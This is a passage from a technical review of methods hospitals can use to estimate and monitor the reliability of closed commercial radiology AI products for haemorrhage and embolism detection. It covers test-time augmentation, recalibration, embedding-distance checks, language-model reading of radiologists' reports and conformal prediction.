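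Label stability gives a rough reading of the system's confidence score, which limits its value for a product that shows the score. The argument for using it with a label-only product is that a rough reading of a hidden score is better than none. Kalita and Singh tested it on one medical dataset, which contains optical coherence tomography images (cross-sections of the retina) with four possible diagnoses. Label stability ranked right answers above wrong ones with a probability of 0.616, compared with 0.778 for the softmax confidence. Across all four of their datasets, the other three being everyday photographs, the averages were 0.700 and 0.876.

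The retinal test was a hard one for label stability. The images were only 28 pixels wide, and one of the six alterations Kalita and Singh used, a two-degree rotation, left images of this size unchanged. With so few effective alterations, and more than 90% of labels staying the same, many answers must have had the same stability score. A larger set of alterations would break some of these ties but would probably not help much with confident mistakes. Among answers with a softmax confidence of at least 90%, stability did no better than guessing (0.508).

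Other medical studies have mostly used scores. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Ayhan and Berens on retinal photographs of patients with diabetes. They ran the model on 128 altered versions of each photograph and used the spread of the middle half of the scores to measure uncertainty. When they referred the most uncertain cases to an expert, the model did better on those that remained. This supports re-running a system on altered images, but if a product shows its score, that score can be used to select uncertain cases without the extra runs. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared confidence measures across many medical datasets, and none of the advanced ones consistently beat plain softmax confidence at finding errors.

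### Which alterations to use

Digital alterations are only a substitute for real second images, and perhaps a weak one. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested skin-cancer classifiers that matched dermatologists on standard benchmarks. Rotating or mirroring a photograph, or changing its brightness or contrast, produced wrong answers for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset. In their telemedicine dataset, such changes flipped the answer for 16 of 101 lesions (16%). The clinic had taken more than one photograph of 79 lesions in that dataset, and 24 of these (30%) got inconsistent answers, about twice the rate for digital alterations. The gap may be smaller for CT, which is more standardised than photography, but checking this would require repeat scans of the same patient, with more radiation each time.

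Strong alterations cause the opposite problem. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a network that correctly classified 90.7% of clean images of bowel tissue but only 40.2% with simulated motion blur. The answers of a product like that would often change under motion blur, so a change reveals little about the individual image.

The right choice of alterations also depends on the product. In *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024) simulated CT artefacts and found that different network designs are vulnerable to different artefacts. A hospital therefore can't assume that alterations suited to one vendor's product will suit another's.

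*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) reports that reversing the order of a scan's slices changed 21.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on one task and 14.4% of GPT-5.4's. Both models are closed, so this shows that outsiders can run such a test. But general-purpose models like these can answer differently even when the input is identical, so a hospital should first run the unaltered scan several times to see how much the answers vary anyway.

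One version of the label count comes with a mathematical guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image and take the most common label. They prove that this majority label stays the same under any change to the image below a certain size, regardless of the model's design. The guarantee covers the majority label rather than the product's original answer, and a stable label can still be wrong.

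### Turning eighteen altered scans into a probability

Le and colleagues wanted a calibrated probability, so they assumed that the closed system returns scores. They altered each CT in six ways. Scaling, rotation and shearing (slanting the image) changed its geometry, while motion blur, noise and undersampling (collecting less scanner data) imitated problems with the scan itself. They applied each alteration at three severities, producing 18 altered copies. A radiologist reviewed the severities for plausibility. Medium undersampling roughly corresponds to halving the radiation dose.

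The product then gives 19 probabilities per scan, one for the original and 18 for the copies. Le and colleagues compared six ways of combining them:

- Equal weighting averages all 19.
- Maximum weighting takes the highest probability that any run gave to each answer.
- Greedy policy search picks up to three runs that together fit a set of labelled scans best, and averages them.
- V-ATTA learns one weight for each type of alteration, shared by its three severities, and blends the weighted average with the original probability.
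- AugTTA learns a separate weight for each of the 19 runs and has no blending step.
- DualTTA, their own method, learns a separate weight for each altered copy and also blends the result with the original.

For a yes/no task, let $p_0$ be the probability of haemorrhage that the product gives the original scan, and $p_1,\dots,p_{18}$ the probabilities for the altered copies. DualTTA first takes a weighted average with learned weights $\theta_m\ge 0$, then blends it with the original:

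$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{18}\theta_m p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{18}\theta_m},\qquad \tilde p=(1-w)\,p_0+w\,\hat p$$

The blending coefficient $w$ has a learned upper limit $\omega$ between 0 and 1. Its value for a particular scan depends on how confident the two probabilities are. Write $c(p)=\max(p,1-p)$ for the confidence in whichever answer is more likely. Then

$$w=\begin{cases}\omega & \text{if } c(\hat p)-c(p_0)>0.10\\[2pt] \text{the largest value up to } \omega \text{ that keeps the original answer} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

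The first line lets the altered copies change the original answer only if their average is more confident than the original by over ten percentage points. In *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), who designed V-ATTA, never let the answer change, so that calibrating a model cannot make it less accurate.

Suppose the learned limit $\omega$ is 0.8, and the product gives a scan a 60% probability of haemorrhage. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses three altered copies instead of 18. The rotated copy gets 0.10 and has weight 2, the noisy copy gets 0.40 and has weight 1, and the heavily blurred copy gets 0.90 but has weight 0, because heavy blur proved useless on the labelled scans. The weighted average is (2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.40) / 3 = 0.20. This is the first scan in the table, and the other two use the same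 $\omega$.

| | First scan | Second scan | Third scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability of haemorrhage, $p_0$ | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Weighted average of the copies, $\hat p$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Difference in confidence | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.70 = 0 | 0.98 − 0.92 = 0.06 |
| Blending coefficient, $w$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Final probability, $\tilde p$ | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
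| Answer | flips to "no haemorrhage" | stays "haemorrhage" | stays "haemorrhage" |

For the second scan, the full coefficient of 0.8 would give 0.38 and change the answer. The system is no more confident on the altered copies than on the original, so DualTTA lowers the coefficient until the result is just above 0.5 and the answer stays "haemorrhage".

The third scan shows a limit of the gate. No probability can exceed 1, so if the original confidence is 0.90 or more, the copies can never exceed it by more than 0.10. The gate therefore stays shut, and DualTTA can lower the confidence to 50% but cannot change the answer. Le and colleagues present the gate as a way to correct overconfident errors, but it can correct only those made with 60% or 80% confidence, for example, and not the most overconfident ones. The third scan ends up at the same 50% as the second, although its altered copies contradict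 the product's original answer far more strongly.

This caution may be sensible for a cleared medical product, whose answers a hospital shouldn't overturn lightly. For the first scan, the hospital could keep the product's label and display 28% as the confidence in it. It would also have to check the product's cut-off, because DualTTA treats any probability above 0.5 as a "yes", whereas a product tuned for high sensitivity may flag scans with probabilities well below that.

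Le and colleagues fit the weights and $\omega$ to labelled scans by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true answer. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. They keep the gate shut during fitting, so they do not tune $\omega$ for the cases where it later overturns an answer.

### Results on embolism and haemorrhage

To simulate closed systems, Le and colleagues took MERLIN, a network already trained on many CT scans, and trained it further to detect pulmonary embolism or haemorrhage. They froze it and used only its output probabilities. For each task they repeated the training three times with different random seeds. The embolism data contained 1,838 scans for fitting the weights and 3,676 for testing, with a prevalence of 24%. The haemorrhage data, from the RSNA collection, contained 2,174 scans for fitting and 4,354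 for testing, with a prevalence of 41%.

The table gives the averages over the three seeds. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Embolism ECE | Embolism Brier | Haemorrhage ECE | Haemorrhage Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Equal weighting | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| Maximum weighting | 0.336 | 0.293 | 0.229 | 0.180 |
| Greedy policy search | 0.206 | 0.215 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
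| V-ATTA | 0.129 | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| AugTTA | 0.159 | 0.197 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| DualTTA | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.240 | 0.231 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.069 |

DualTTA cut the ECE by 54% for embolism and 43% for haemorrhage. Combining the runs by maximum weighting made calibration much worse on both tasks, because it picks the most confident run for each answer. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores separate patients with and without the condition, hardly changed. For haemorrhage it was between roughly 0.94 and 0.96 with every method, and for embolism it stayed near 0.651.

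DualTTA's lead over V-ATTA is less certain. On embolism, the standard deviation of the ECE across seeds was 0.041 for DualTTA and 0.030 for V-ATTA, both larger than the 0.020 difference between their average ECEs. On haemorrhage, the two methods are practically tied. Le and colleagues' data support learned weights plus blending over simple averaging, but don't show that the gate or the finer weights add anything.

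The large improvement on embolism also started from a very weak model. Its AUC of 0.651 means that a randomly chosen patient with a clot scores higher than one without a clot only 65% of the time. The commercial embolism product that Mansuri and colleagues evaluated was far more accurate, and a hospital would not buy one as poor as the simulated model. The haemorrhage result, where the gain was much smaller, is more relevant to real products.

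### Recalibrating the score without extra runs

On haemorrhage, temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.032, which is hardly different from DualTTA's 0.029 given the variation between seeds. It fits a single number and runs the model once. For a yes/no product, a hospital can apply it without the model's internals by dividing the log-odds of the score by that number, as shown earlier. Temperature scaling is therefore a fair alternative to DualTTA for closed systems that show a score, and it needs far less computation.

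On embolism, temperature scaling achieved nothing. A likely reason is that it can only move probabilities towards 50% or away from it. If a model gives most patients a probability near 50% when only 24% have a clot, every probability has to come down, and no temperature does that. Platt scaling, an older method of which temperature scaling is a variant, fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and an offset $b$:

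$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

Here $p$ is the product's probability and $q$ is the corrected probability. With $a=0.5$ and $b=-1.15$, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.24 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.49. A hospital can fit $a$ and $b$ on the same labelled scans that DualTTA needs.

Le and colleagues did not test this two-parameter correction, but the Brier scores suggest it would have been a strong baseline. A forecaster who ignored the scans and gave every patient a 24% probability of embolism would have an expected Brier score of 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182, about the same as DualTTA's 0.185, and an ECE close to zero. Platt scaling with $a=0$ and $b=-1.15$ gives the same constant forecast, so a properly fitted version should do at least about as well on similar patients. On haemorrhage, the equivalent constant forecast would score 0.242, far worse than any method in the table, because the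 model's scores are very informative for that task.

The comparison would show whether the altered scans contribute anything on embolism beyond a general downward shift. The cleanest version would apply Platt scaling to both the original probabilities and DualTTA's output, then compare the Brier scores. Any advantage DualTTA kept would have to come from the extra runs. Kalita and Singh ran a similar comparison for stability. Adding label stability and the change in confidence to a model that already used the softmax confidence and the margin changed its ability to find errors by no more than 0.001.

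Averaging the scores may work better than counting flips. In the same study, on 14 networks trained on small photographs, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies ranked right answers above wrong ones with a probability of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the confidence on the original alone. On noisy photographs, where the networks were badly overconfident, a consistency score based on blurred copies alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. Low-dose CT is noisy too, so blurring might also help there. But when Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of consistency and confidence on other kinds of image damage, its advantage on noisy images fell to 0.002. A hospital would therefore need labelled examples of the kind of noise it expects.

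Another limitation of DualTTA, which Platt scaling doesn't share, is that its output always lies between the lowest and highest of the 19 probabilities, because it is a weighted average of them. If a product gives 0.95 to every version of a scan, DualTTA returns 0.95, even if such answers are right only 80% of the time. The original V-ATTA avoids this by weighting logits, which can shrink or stretch the scores before averaging. Le and colleagues switched to probabilities because closed systems don't reveal logits, but for a yes/no task the log-odds would have worked just as well.

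### What a hospital would need

Both DualTTA and Platt scaling depend on a probability score. If a label-only product returns "haemorrhage", one could enter it as a probability of 1, and "no haemorrhage" as 0. The original confidence is then always 100%, the gate never opens, and DualTTA reduces to a weighted form of label stability:

$$\text{confidence}=\max\left(0.5,\;1-\omega+\omega\,S_\theta\right)$$

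where $S_\theta$ is the weighted share of copies with the same answer. An answer that survives every alteration gets a confidence of 100%, which is too high for any real product. The fitting would fail as well, since a single wrong answer at 100% confidence carries an infinite penalty. The hospital would do better to use its labelled scans to measure how often "haemorrhage" is right when all 18 copies agree, when 15 to 17 agree, and so on. None of the studies described here did this with a commercial label-only product.

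The labelled scans have to come from the hospital's own patients. Young and colleagues calibrated their skin classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. On the telemedicine photographs, their main model was right 77.2% of the time, but its calibration had predicted 90.7%. DualTTA needs a modest amount of data compared with EMM because it has only 19 numbers to learn. Le and colleagues used about 2,000 scans per task, and Conde and colleagues used 1,000 images. Platt scaling, which has two numbers to learn, could probably work with fewer.

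The remaining drawback is computing time. A hospital that performs 100 head CTs a day would have to put 1,900 scans through the product. The product must also accept altered files, and its maker must permit the extra use. The time per scan may rise by more than the number of runs, as it did for Kalita and Singh, who needed seven runs per image but found that the whole procedure took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run. The delay matters for triage software unless the altered copies run in parallel or after the first alert. Le and colleagues found that, for haemorrhage, a single type of alteration at three severities calibrated about as well as the full set, which would reduce the extra runs from 18 to three, but for embolism the full set was clearly better.

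## The case for comparing with past cases and radiologists' reports

A hospital that has used a product for a year has thousands of earlier scans, each with the product's answer and a radiologist's report. It can use these records to check the product, either by measuring how closely a new scan resembles earlier ones on which the product was right or by comparing the product's answers with what the radiologists wrote. Neither method requires running the product again, or training five detectors for every finding as EMM does.

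### Distance from earlier scans

Comparing scans by computer requires a compact description of each one. A neural network that has learned from many images can turn a scan into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and similar scans should get similar lists. The individual numbers usually have no clear meaning. If one pictures each list as an arrow, the cosine distance between scans $a$ and $b$ measures how far their arrows point in different directions:

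$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the two lists multiplied number by number and summed, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and two earlier scans without a bleed have the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4). The product then outputs "no haemorrhage" for two new scans.

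| New scan | Distance to (4, 3) | Distance to (3, 4) | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| (0, 5) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The first scan looks like the earlier normal ones, so there is little reason to doubt the answer. With a threshold of 0.10, the hospital would ask a radiologist to look at the second scan again.

*Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* (Carey) describes a method of this kind that Camila Gonzalez and colleagues at Stanford presented at RSNA's 2025 meeting. They collected 4,648 head CTs and used a language model to extract the haemorrhage findings from the reports. They also retrained an existing vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, on the reports. For each scan, they then computed the mean cosine distance to the true negatives in the training set, which were scans without a bleed on which the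 commercial product had also found none.

The product missed 206 of the 567 bleeds in the test set, a sensitivity of 64%, and its specificity was 83%. Gonzalez and colleagues chose distance thresholds on separate validation scans and raised the sensitivity to 75%, or to 81% with a more aggressive threshold. These thresholds caught about 64 and 98 of the missed bleeds, respectively.

The effect on false positives is less clear, because Carey mentions moderate rises but gives no figures. Any method that flags more scans will find more bleeds, so the result should be compared with random flagging. To catch 64 of the 206 missed bleeds by chance, a hospital would have to flag 31% of the scans that the product had cleared, and specificity would fall from 83% to about 57%. For the 81% setting, it would fall to about 44%. A "moderate" rise presumably means a much smaller drop than this, so the distance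 probably carries information about missed bleeds. The product's maker might have achieved the same by lowering the product's cut-off, but a hospital with a label-only product can't try that.

Averaging the distances also has a drawback. For a new scan $x$ and $N$ earlier scans $r_i$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(x,r_i)=1-\frac{x}{\|x\|}\cdot\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{r_i}{\|r_i\|}\right)$$

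The bracket is the same for every new scan, so the method in effect compares each patient with one average brain. A patient with an old stroke or previous surgery may differ greatly from this average without having any bleeding, even if the archive contains several similar patients. Measuring each new scan's distance from the nearest few earlier scans would probably handle such patients better.

Embeddings can also show whether a hospital's scans are changing as a group. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) uses them this way, with a general medical imaging model that needs no extra training at each site. This monitoring can warn a hospital that its patients or scanners have changed, but it doesn't assess whether the AI's answer for an individual patient is reliable.

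### Small lesions in the embedding

Products tend to miss small bleeds, so the method depends on whether a small bleed changes the embedding. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. They tested five "frozen" vision transformers, meaning they used the models without further training, on about 493,000 chest X-rays. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, computes a list of numbers for each, and combines the lists into one embedding for the whole image.

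One experiment blurred a square of 8 × 8 pixels in X-rays that were 1,024 pixels wide, an area somewhat smaller than a 4 mm lung nodule would cover. A simple classifier was then trained to detect the blur from each image's embedding. Its AUC was between 0.500 and 0.503 for every model, about the same as guessing. The blur was detectable in the pixels, since a network trained for the task reached an AUC of 0.983 on one dataset when it was given only the area around the square.

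The loss seems to happen when the model combines the patches. If a lesion affects 2 patches out of 1,000, a plain average retains only 0.2% of the change. When the classifier used only the patches that touched an alteration, its AUC rose to at least 0.99. Part of that result may come from how the experiment selected patches, because the AUC was also above 0.99 for an even smaller blur of 4 × 4 pixels, where the purpose-trained network's AUC was only 0.685.

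The test on real lesions is more convincing. Muthyala and colleagues used 3,543 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. With whole-image embeddings from a model trained on chest X-rays, the AUC for detecting nodules was 0.854 for larger nodules and 0.611 for smaller ones. With only the patches inside the boxes, every model reached at least 0.899 for every type of lesion, and the gap between small and large lesions nearly disappeared. But somebody has to draw the box, and a hospital checking for a missed bleed doesn't know where to draw it.

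These results may not carry over to Gonzalez and colleagues' method. Chest X-rays are flat images, unlike head CTs, and the Stanford team retrained their model on reports, which mention small bleeds and could teach the model to preserve them. Their method caught nearly half of the missed bleeds at the higher setting, so the embedding must have kept some useful information. However, the method might have detected something other than blood. Muthyala and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models recognised a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. A surgical drain on a head CT could similarly indicate a bleed. Breaking down the 98 recovered bleeds by size would do much to settle the question.

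### Reading the radiologists' reports

The other check needs no image analysis. A language model turns the radiologist's report into a yes or no to compare with the product's answer, as in the evaluations of Aidoc's products. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a haemorrhage product from Viz.ai. The product sends its yes or no to a database. Once a day, a script fetches the finished reports, extracts the closing summary (the "impression") and asks several language models whether it describes an acute haemorrhage. The hospital can then review the scans for which the two answers differ. Flanders and colleagues consider a panel of image models ideal for checking the product but too expensive.

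Adapting the approach to a different finding requires new instructions for the language model rather than thousands of labelled scans. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring*, a study on Aidoc's website, applied the approach to an embolism product across 11,999 scans, with people overseeing the language model.

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset of 332,809 head CTs from 37 American radiology practices. Aidoc's haemorrhage product had flagged 13,569 of them. ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports. To check its extractions, radiologists reviewed 200 randomly chosen flagged cases without seeing the AI's answers. According to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the study, ChatGPT made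 one error in the 200 cases, because the relevant sentence was outside the report's impression section.

This accuracy of 99.5% measures only how well the model read the reports. The radiologists who wrote them had missed seven bleeds that Aidoc's product found. The language model's score includes only one error, so it can't have counted all these misses against the model. The same review found 71 false positives, so at most about 65% of the product's positive answers were correct. The review provides no NPV, because the product had flagged all 200 cases. Carey notes in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that the researchers came from Baylor College of Medicine and the research institute of Radiology Partners, the company whose practices supplied the data.

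Flanders and colleagues got less favourable results. They reviewed 1,726 reports by hand, mostly ones where the product and the language models disagreed. The reviewers couldn't tell whether 236 of these (14%) described a haemorrhage, for instance because the report said only that nothing had changed. GPT-4o was right on 78% of the rest. These cases were deliberately difficult, whereas Rohren and colleagues sampled flagged scans at random and first refined their instructions on over 1,000 reports. Flanders and colleagues' instructions also led the models to count scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull. Newer language models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but they can't recover a finding that the report doesn't state.

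The choice of language model changed how good the product appeared to be. All four rows below describe the same product on the same 29,766 scans. The last column is calculated from the other two and the product's 1,469 positive answers.

| Who read the reports | Product's sensitivity | Product's PPV | Reports counted as haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% | about 1,700 |
| Three best models | 53% | 62% | about 1,700 |
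| Nine models, at least five agreeing | 50% | 71% | about 2,100 |
| Eight models, at least four agreeing | 46% | 74% | about 2,400 |

Software that interprets reports more leniently finds haemorrhages in more of them, so more of the product's positive answers look right and more of its negative answers look like misses. A radiologist could treat a flag quite differently at 59% confidence than at 74%, and here the gap comes entirely from how software interpreted the reports.

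Flanders and colleagues recommend a group of models over GPT-4o alone, partly because the groups' answers matched the product's more closely. This agreement is weak evidence for using a group, since the group's purpose is to check whether the product is right. The group of eight matched the human reviewers' judgments only 65% of the time, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because the reviewers concentrated on cases where the group disagreed with the product.

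### What a late answer is good for

Radiologists' reports arrive too late to help with the scans they describe. In *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025), the AI result took 3 minutes on average, while the report came 35 minutes after the CT, and in some cases 5 hours after. Faster reporting wouldn't solve the problem, because the radiologist needs to know how far to trust the product while she is making the decision that the report records.

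A comparison straight after she signs the report could still help the patient. Most of the seven bleeds that radiologists missed in Rohren and colleagues' sample were from night shifts in emergency rooms, and an immediate alert might have prompted someone to look again. The sample would have produced about 78 alerts, 71 for false positives and seven for real bleeds, so about one in eleven would have revealed a missed bleed. For a condition this dangerous, those alerts seem worth a second look, although bleeds that both the product and the radiologist miss would never trigger one.

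The more established use is to measure local accuracy. If a hospital stores the product's answer and confidence category for each scan, it can later count how often the reports agreed with the answers in each category. It can then use these counts to attach a probability to each category. Large hospital systems can collect them quickly. In *Beyond FDA Clearance*, Dapamede, Li and colleagues (2024) used a small language model running locally to evaluate two commercial products on 8,966 embolism scans and 14,637 head CTs. Willemink (2026), in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, reports that the full version of Chavoshi and colleagues' haemorrhage study covers 101,944 head CTs from 17 hospitals. People checked some of the study's labels by hand.

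A single hospital would have a harder time. In Flanders and colleagues' data, the product flagged 1,469 scans at 14 hospitals in about ten months, roughly ten per hospital per month. Measuring a PPV of 65% to within five percentage points requires about 350 flagged scans, which an average hospital would need nearly three years to collect. Measuring PPV separately for three categories of flags would take even longer, and the maker may have updated the product by then.

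Pooling data from several hospitals is faster but can hide local differences. Rohren and colleagues found that the odds of a flag being false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE scanners. If 30% of flags were false on a GE scanner, about 75% would be false on a Philips one. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 200 cases, but even a much smaller difference would be a reason to keep separate figures for each type of scanner.

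### How radiologists monitor AI in practice

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Few had anything like this in place. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, largely because their projects were still being evaluated. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, usually during the initial evaluation. Only one radiologist described using language processing to extract diagnoses from reports. Chow and colleagues looked for people with experience or an interest in AI, so ordinary departments were probably doing less.

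Some participants distrusted automated reading of reports. One objected that with a language tool "you have two variables", since either the tool or the product could be wrong. Flanders and colleagues' results support this objection. A hospital can partly address it by checking a sample of the tool's answers by hand, as Rohren and colleagues did, but the sample should include scans the product cleared as well as those it flagged.

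Radiologists could instead click a button to record whether they agree with the AI, but participants said that busy colleagues don't do this consistently and tend to click for errors more than for correct answers. If they record every error but only half of the correct answers, a product that is wrong 10% of the time will appear to be wrong 18% of the time.

One department had its radiologists enter a designated code when they reported a chest X-ray, which made the comparison with the AI easier. If every report contained such a code for haemorrhage, a language model wouldn't have to interpret ambiguous wording. But someone would still have to enter the codes and review the disagreements. The participants' most common complaint was that they had no time or staff for monitoring, and one had done it as an unpaid volunteer.

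## The case for getting confidence from the system or its maker

The company that built a product can do much of the monitoring once for all its customers, and it starts with far more information than a hospital has. It has the training scans, so it can measure how closely a new patient's scan resembles them. It has the score behind each label, which a hospital can recover only roughly by altering images. It also has the network's intermediate values. On this view, training five extra networks or processing 18 altered copies of an image is a lot of work to reconstruct something the maker already has, and buyers and regulators should demand a confidence score with every answer, along with evidence that the score is right for patients like theirs.

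Siemens Healthineers is already close to offering confidence scores for haemorrhage detection. Its product, syngo.CT Brain Hemorrhage VB60, shows users a single image with a graphic that reads "suspected bleeding" for a positive scan and "processing completed" for a negative one, but no confidence score. The prototype that Tombach and colleagues tested at the University Hospital of Würzburg has the same triage function, but it also outlines the bleed, names its type and gives a confidence score from 50% to 100%, so Siemens can evidently compute a score for this kind of software.

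### A supplied score on head CTs

The prototype's score combines how far the calibrated probability of haemorrhage is from the cut-off with a measure from Dempster–Shafer theory. This theory tracks both a probability and how much evidence supports it. In *Detection of Acute or Subacute Hemorrhage on Noncontrast CT Head Scans*, Gibson, Georgescu and colleagues (2026) describe a Siemens model that does this by estimating a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each probability of haemorrhage is.

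Beta distributions with parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both have an average of 50%, but their standard deviations are 5 and 29 percentage points, respectively. Two scans with these distributions would get the same probability, though the first contains plenty of conflicting evidence and the second hardly any evidence. An outsider who sees only the probability can't tell them apart.

*Artificial Intelligence with Statistical Confidence Scores* (2022) reports results for both measures on 2,947 scans from seven centres that had supplied development data and 16,764 scans from three that had not. It measures accuracy with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Keeping only the 80% of scans with the highest classifier confidence raised the index from 0.84 to 0.93 at the seven centres and from 0.78 to 0.88 at the other three. The second improvement is equivalent to raising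 both sensitivity and specificity from 89% to 94%. The Dempster–Shafer measure gave nearly the same results, so tracking the amount of evidence helped little here. In a simulated reading queue, using either measure to order the scans shortened reporting times by about a quarter compared with using the AI's answers alone.

These accuracy figures leave out a fifth of the scans, which probably include many of the hardest. Gibson and colleagues note that the confidence scores depend partly on the volume of the bleed, so small bleeds are likely to be among the excluded scans. The team also calibrated the system on 400 scans from the three outside centres before testing it there. A hospital that skipped this step might get worse results.

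The Würzburg study shows how one hospital could use a supplied confidence score. Of 2,960 scans, 314 had a bleed. The prototype found 294 of these, missed 20 and returned 101 false positives. Tombach and colleagues then tried confidence thresholds from 55% to 100%. They reclassified every scan below the threshold as positive, so that a radiologist would review it, and settled on 60%.

At this threshold, radiologists would have to review 73 more scans, or 2.5% of the total. The number of missed bleeds among them is uncertain, because the paper reports seven more detections but only three fewer misses, and these should be equal. A random 73 of the prototype's 2,565 negative answers would include 0.6 missed bleeds on average, so the score found about five to 12 times as many as random selection would. However, at least 13 of the 20 missed bleeds had a confidence of 60% or more and would still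 have been missed.

Tombach and colleagues also report that the threshold raised the AUC from 0.797 to 0.865, but these figures are hard to interpret. A detector with the prototype's sensitivity of 93.6% and specificity of 96.2% must have an AUC of at least 0.90, so 0.797 presumably measures something other than how well it detects bleeds. The counts are a better guide, though they are probably somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold on the same scans, which all came from one scanner model.

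### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

A maker could go further and use conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The method needs a score for each scan and some labelled scans not used in training. Suppose a maker has 99 such scans with a bleed and 99 without, and wants the set to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time.

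1. Sort the 99 scans with a bleed by their haemorrhage score and find the tenth lowest, say 0.30.
2. Sort the 99 scans without a bleed and find the tenth highest score, say 0.55.
3. For a new scan, include "haemorrhage" in the set if the score is at least 0.30.
4. Include "no haemorrhage" if the score is at most 0.55.

| Score of the new scan | Set of possible answers |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | haemorrhage |
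| 0.40 | haemorrhage, no haemorrhage |
| 0.10 | no haemorrhage |

The middle scan gets both answers, which means that the product can't decide at this error rate and a radiologist has to.

The guarantee has a short proof. If a new patient with a bleed comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, her score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among theirs. Ten of these positions lie below the tenth-lowest score, so the chance that the set wrongly leaves out "haemorrhage" is 10%. For $n$ earlier scans and an error rate $\alpha$, one uses the $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$-th lowest score, and then

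$$P(\text{set contains the right answer}\mid\text{patient has a bleed})\ge 1-\alpha$$

The same argument works for patients without a bleed.

The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that the new scan and the earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner can break this assumption, but a change in prevalence alone doesn't, because the procedure handles patients with and without a bleed separately, an approach known as Mondrian conformal prediction.

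The guarantee doesn't directly answer the radiologist's question. Among 2,000 patients at 5% prevalence, 100 have a bleed. Suppose 70 of them get the set "haemorrhage" alone. Up to 10% of the other 1,900 patients, or 190, can get the same set without violating the guarantee. If all 190 did, "haemorrhage" would be right for only 70 of the 260 patients who got it, or 27%, even though the error rate is the guaranteed 10%.

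A label-only product can't offer much here either. The Aidoc haemorrhage product found 81.5% of bleeds in use. To include "haemorrhage" for 90% of patients with a bleed, every "no haemorrhage" answer would have to become "haemorrhage or no haemorrhage". A hospital could get finer sets by applying the procedure to an outside measure, such as the share of altered copies of a scan that keep the same label.

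*Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Gamble, Faghani and Erickson, 2024) applied Mondrian conformal prediction to a network that finds five types of bleed on individual CT slices. The paper counted a slice as challenging if the prediction set for one location contained both the presence and the absence of a type, or several types. This rule flagged 6,837 of 6,856 slices from scans on which three radiologists had disagreed, and none of the 1,545 test slices from scans on which they had agreed.

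This separation is impressive, but the flags do not reliably detect errors. On the 1,545 unflagged slices, the network still produced 187 false positives and 153 false negatives. A radiologist who trusted every unflagged answer would have had no warning of these 340 errors.

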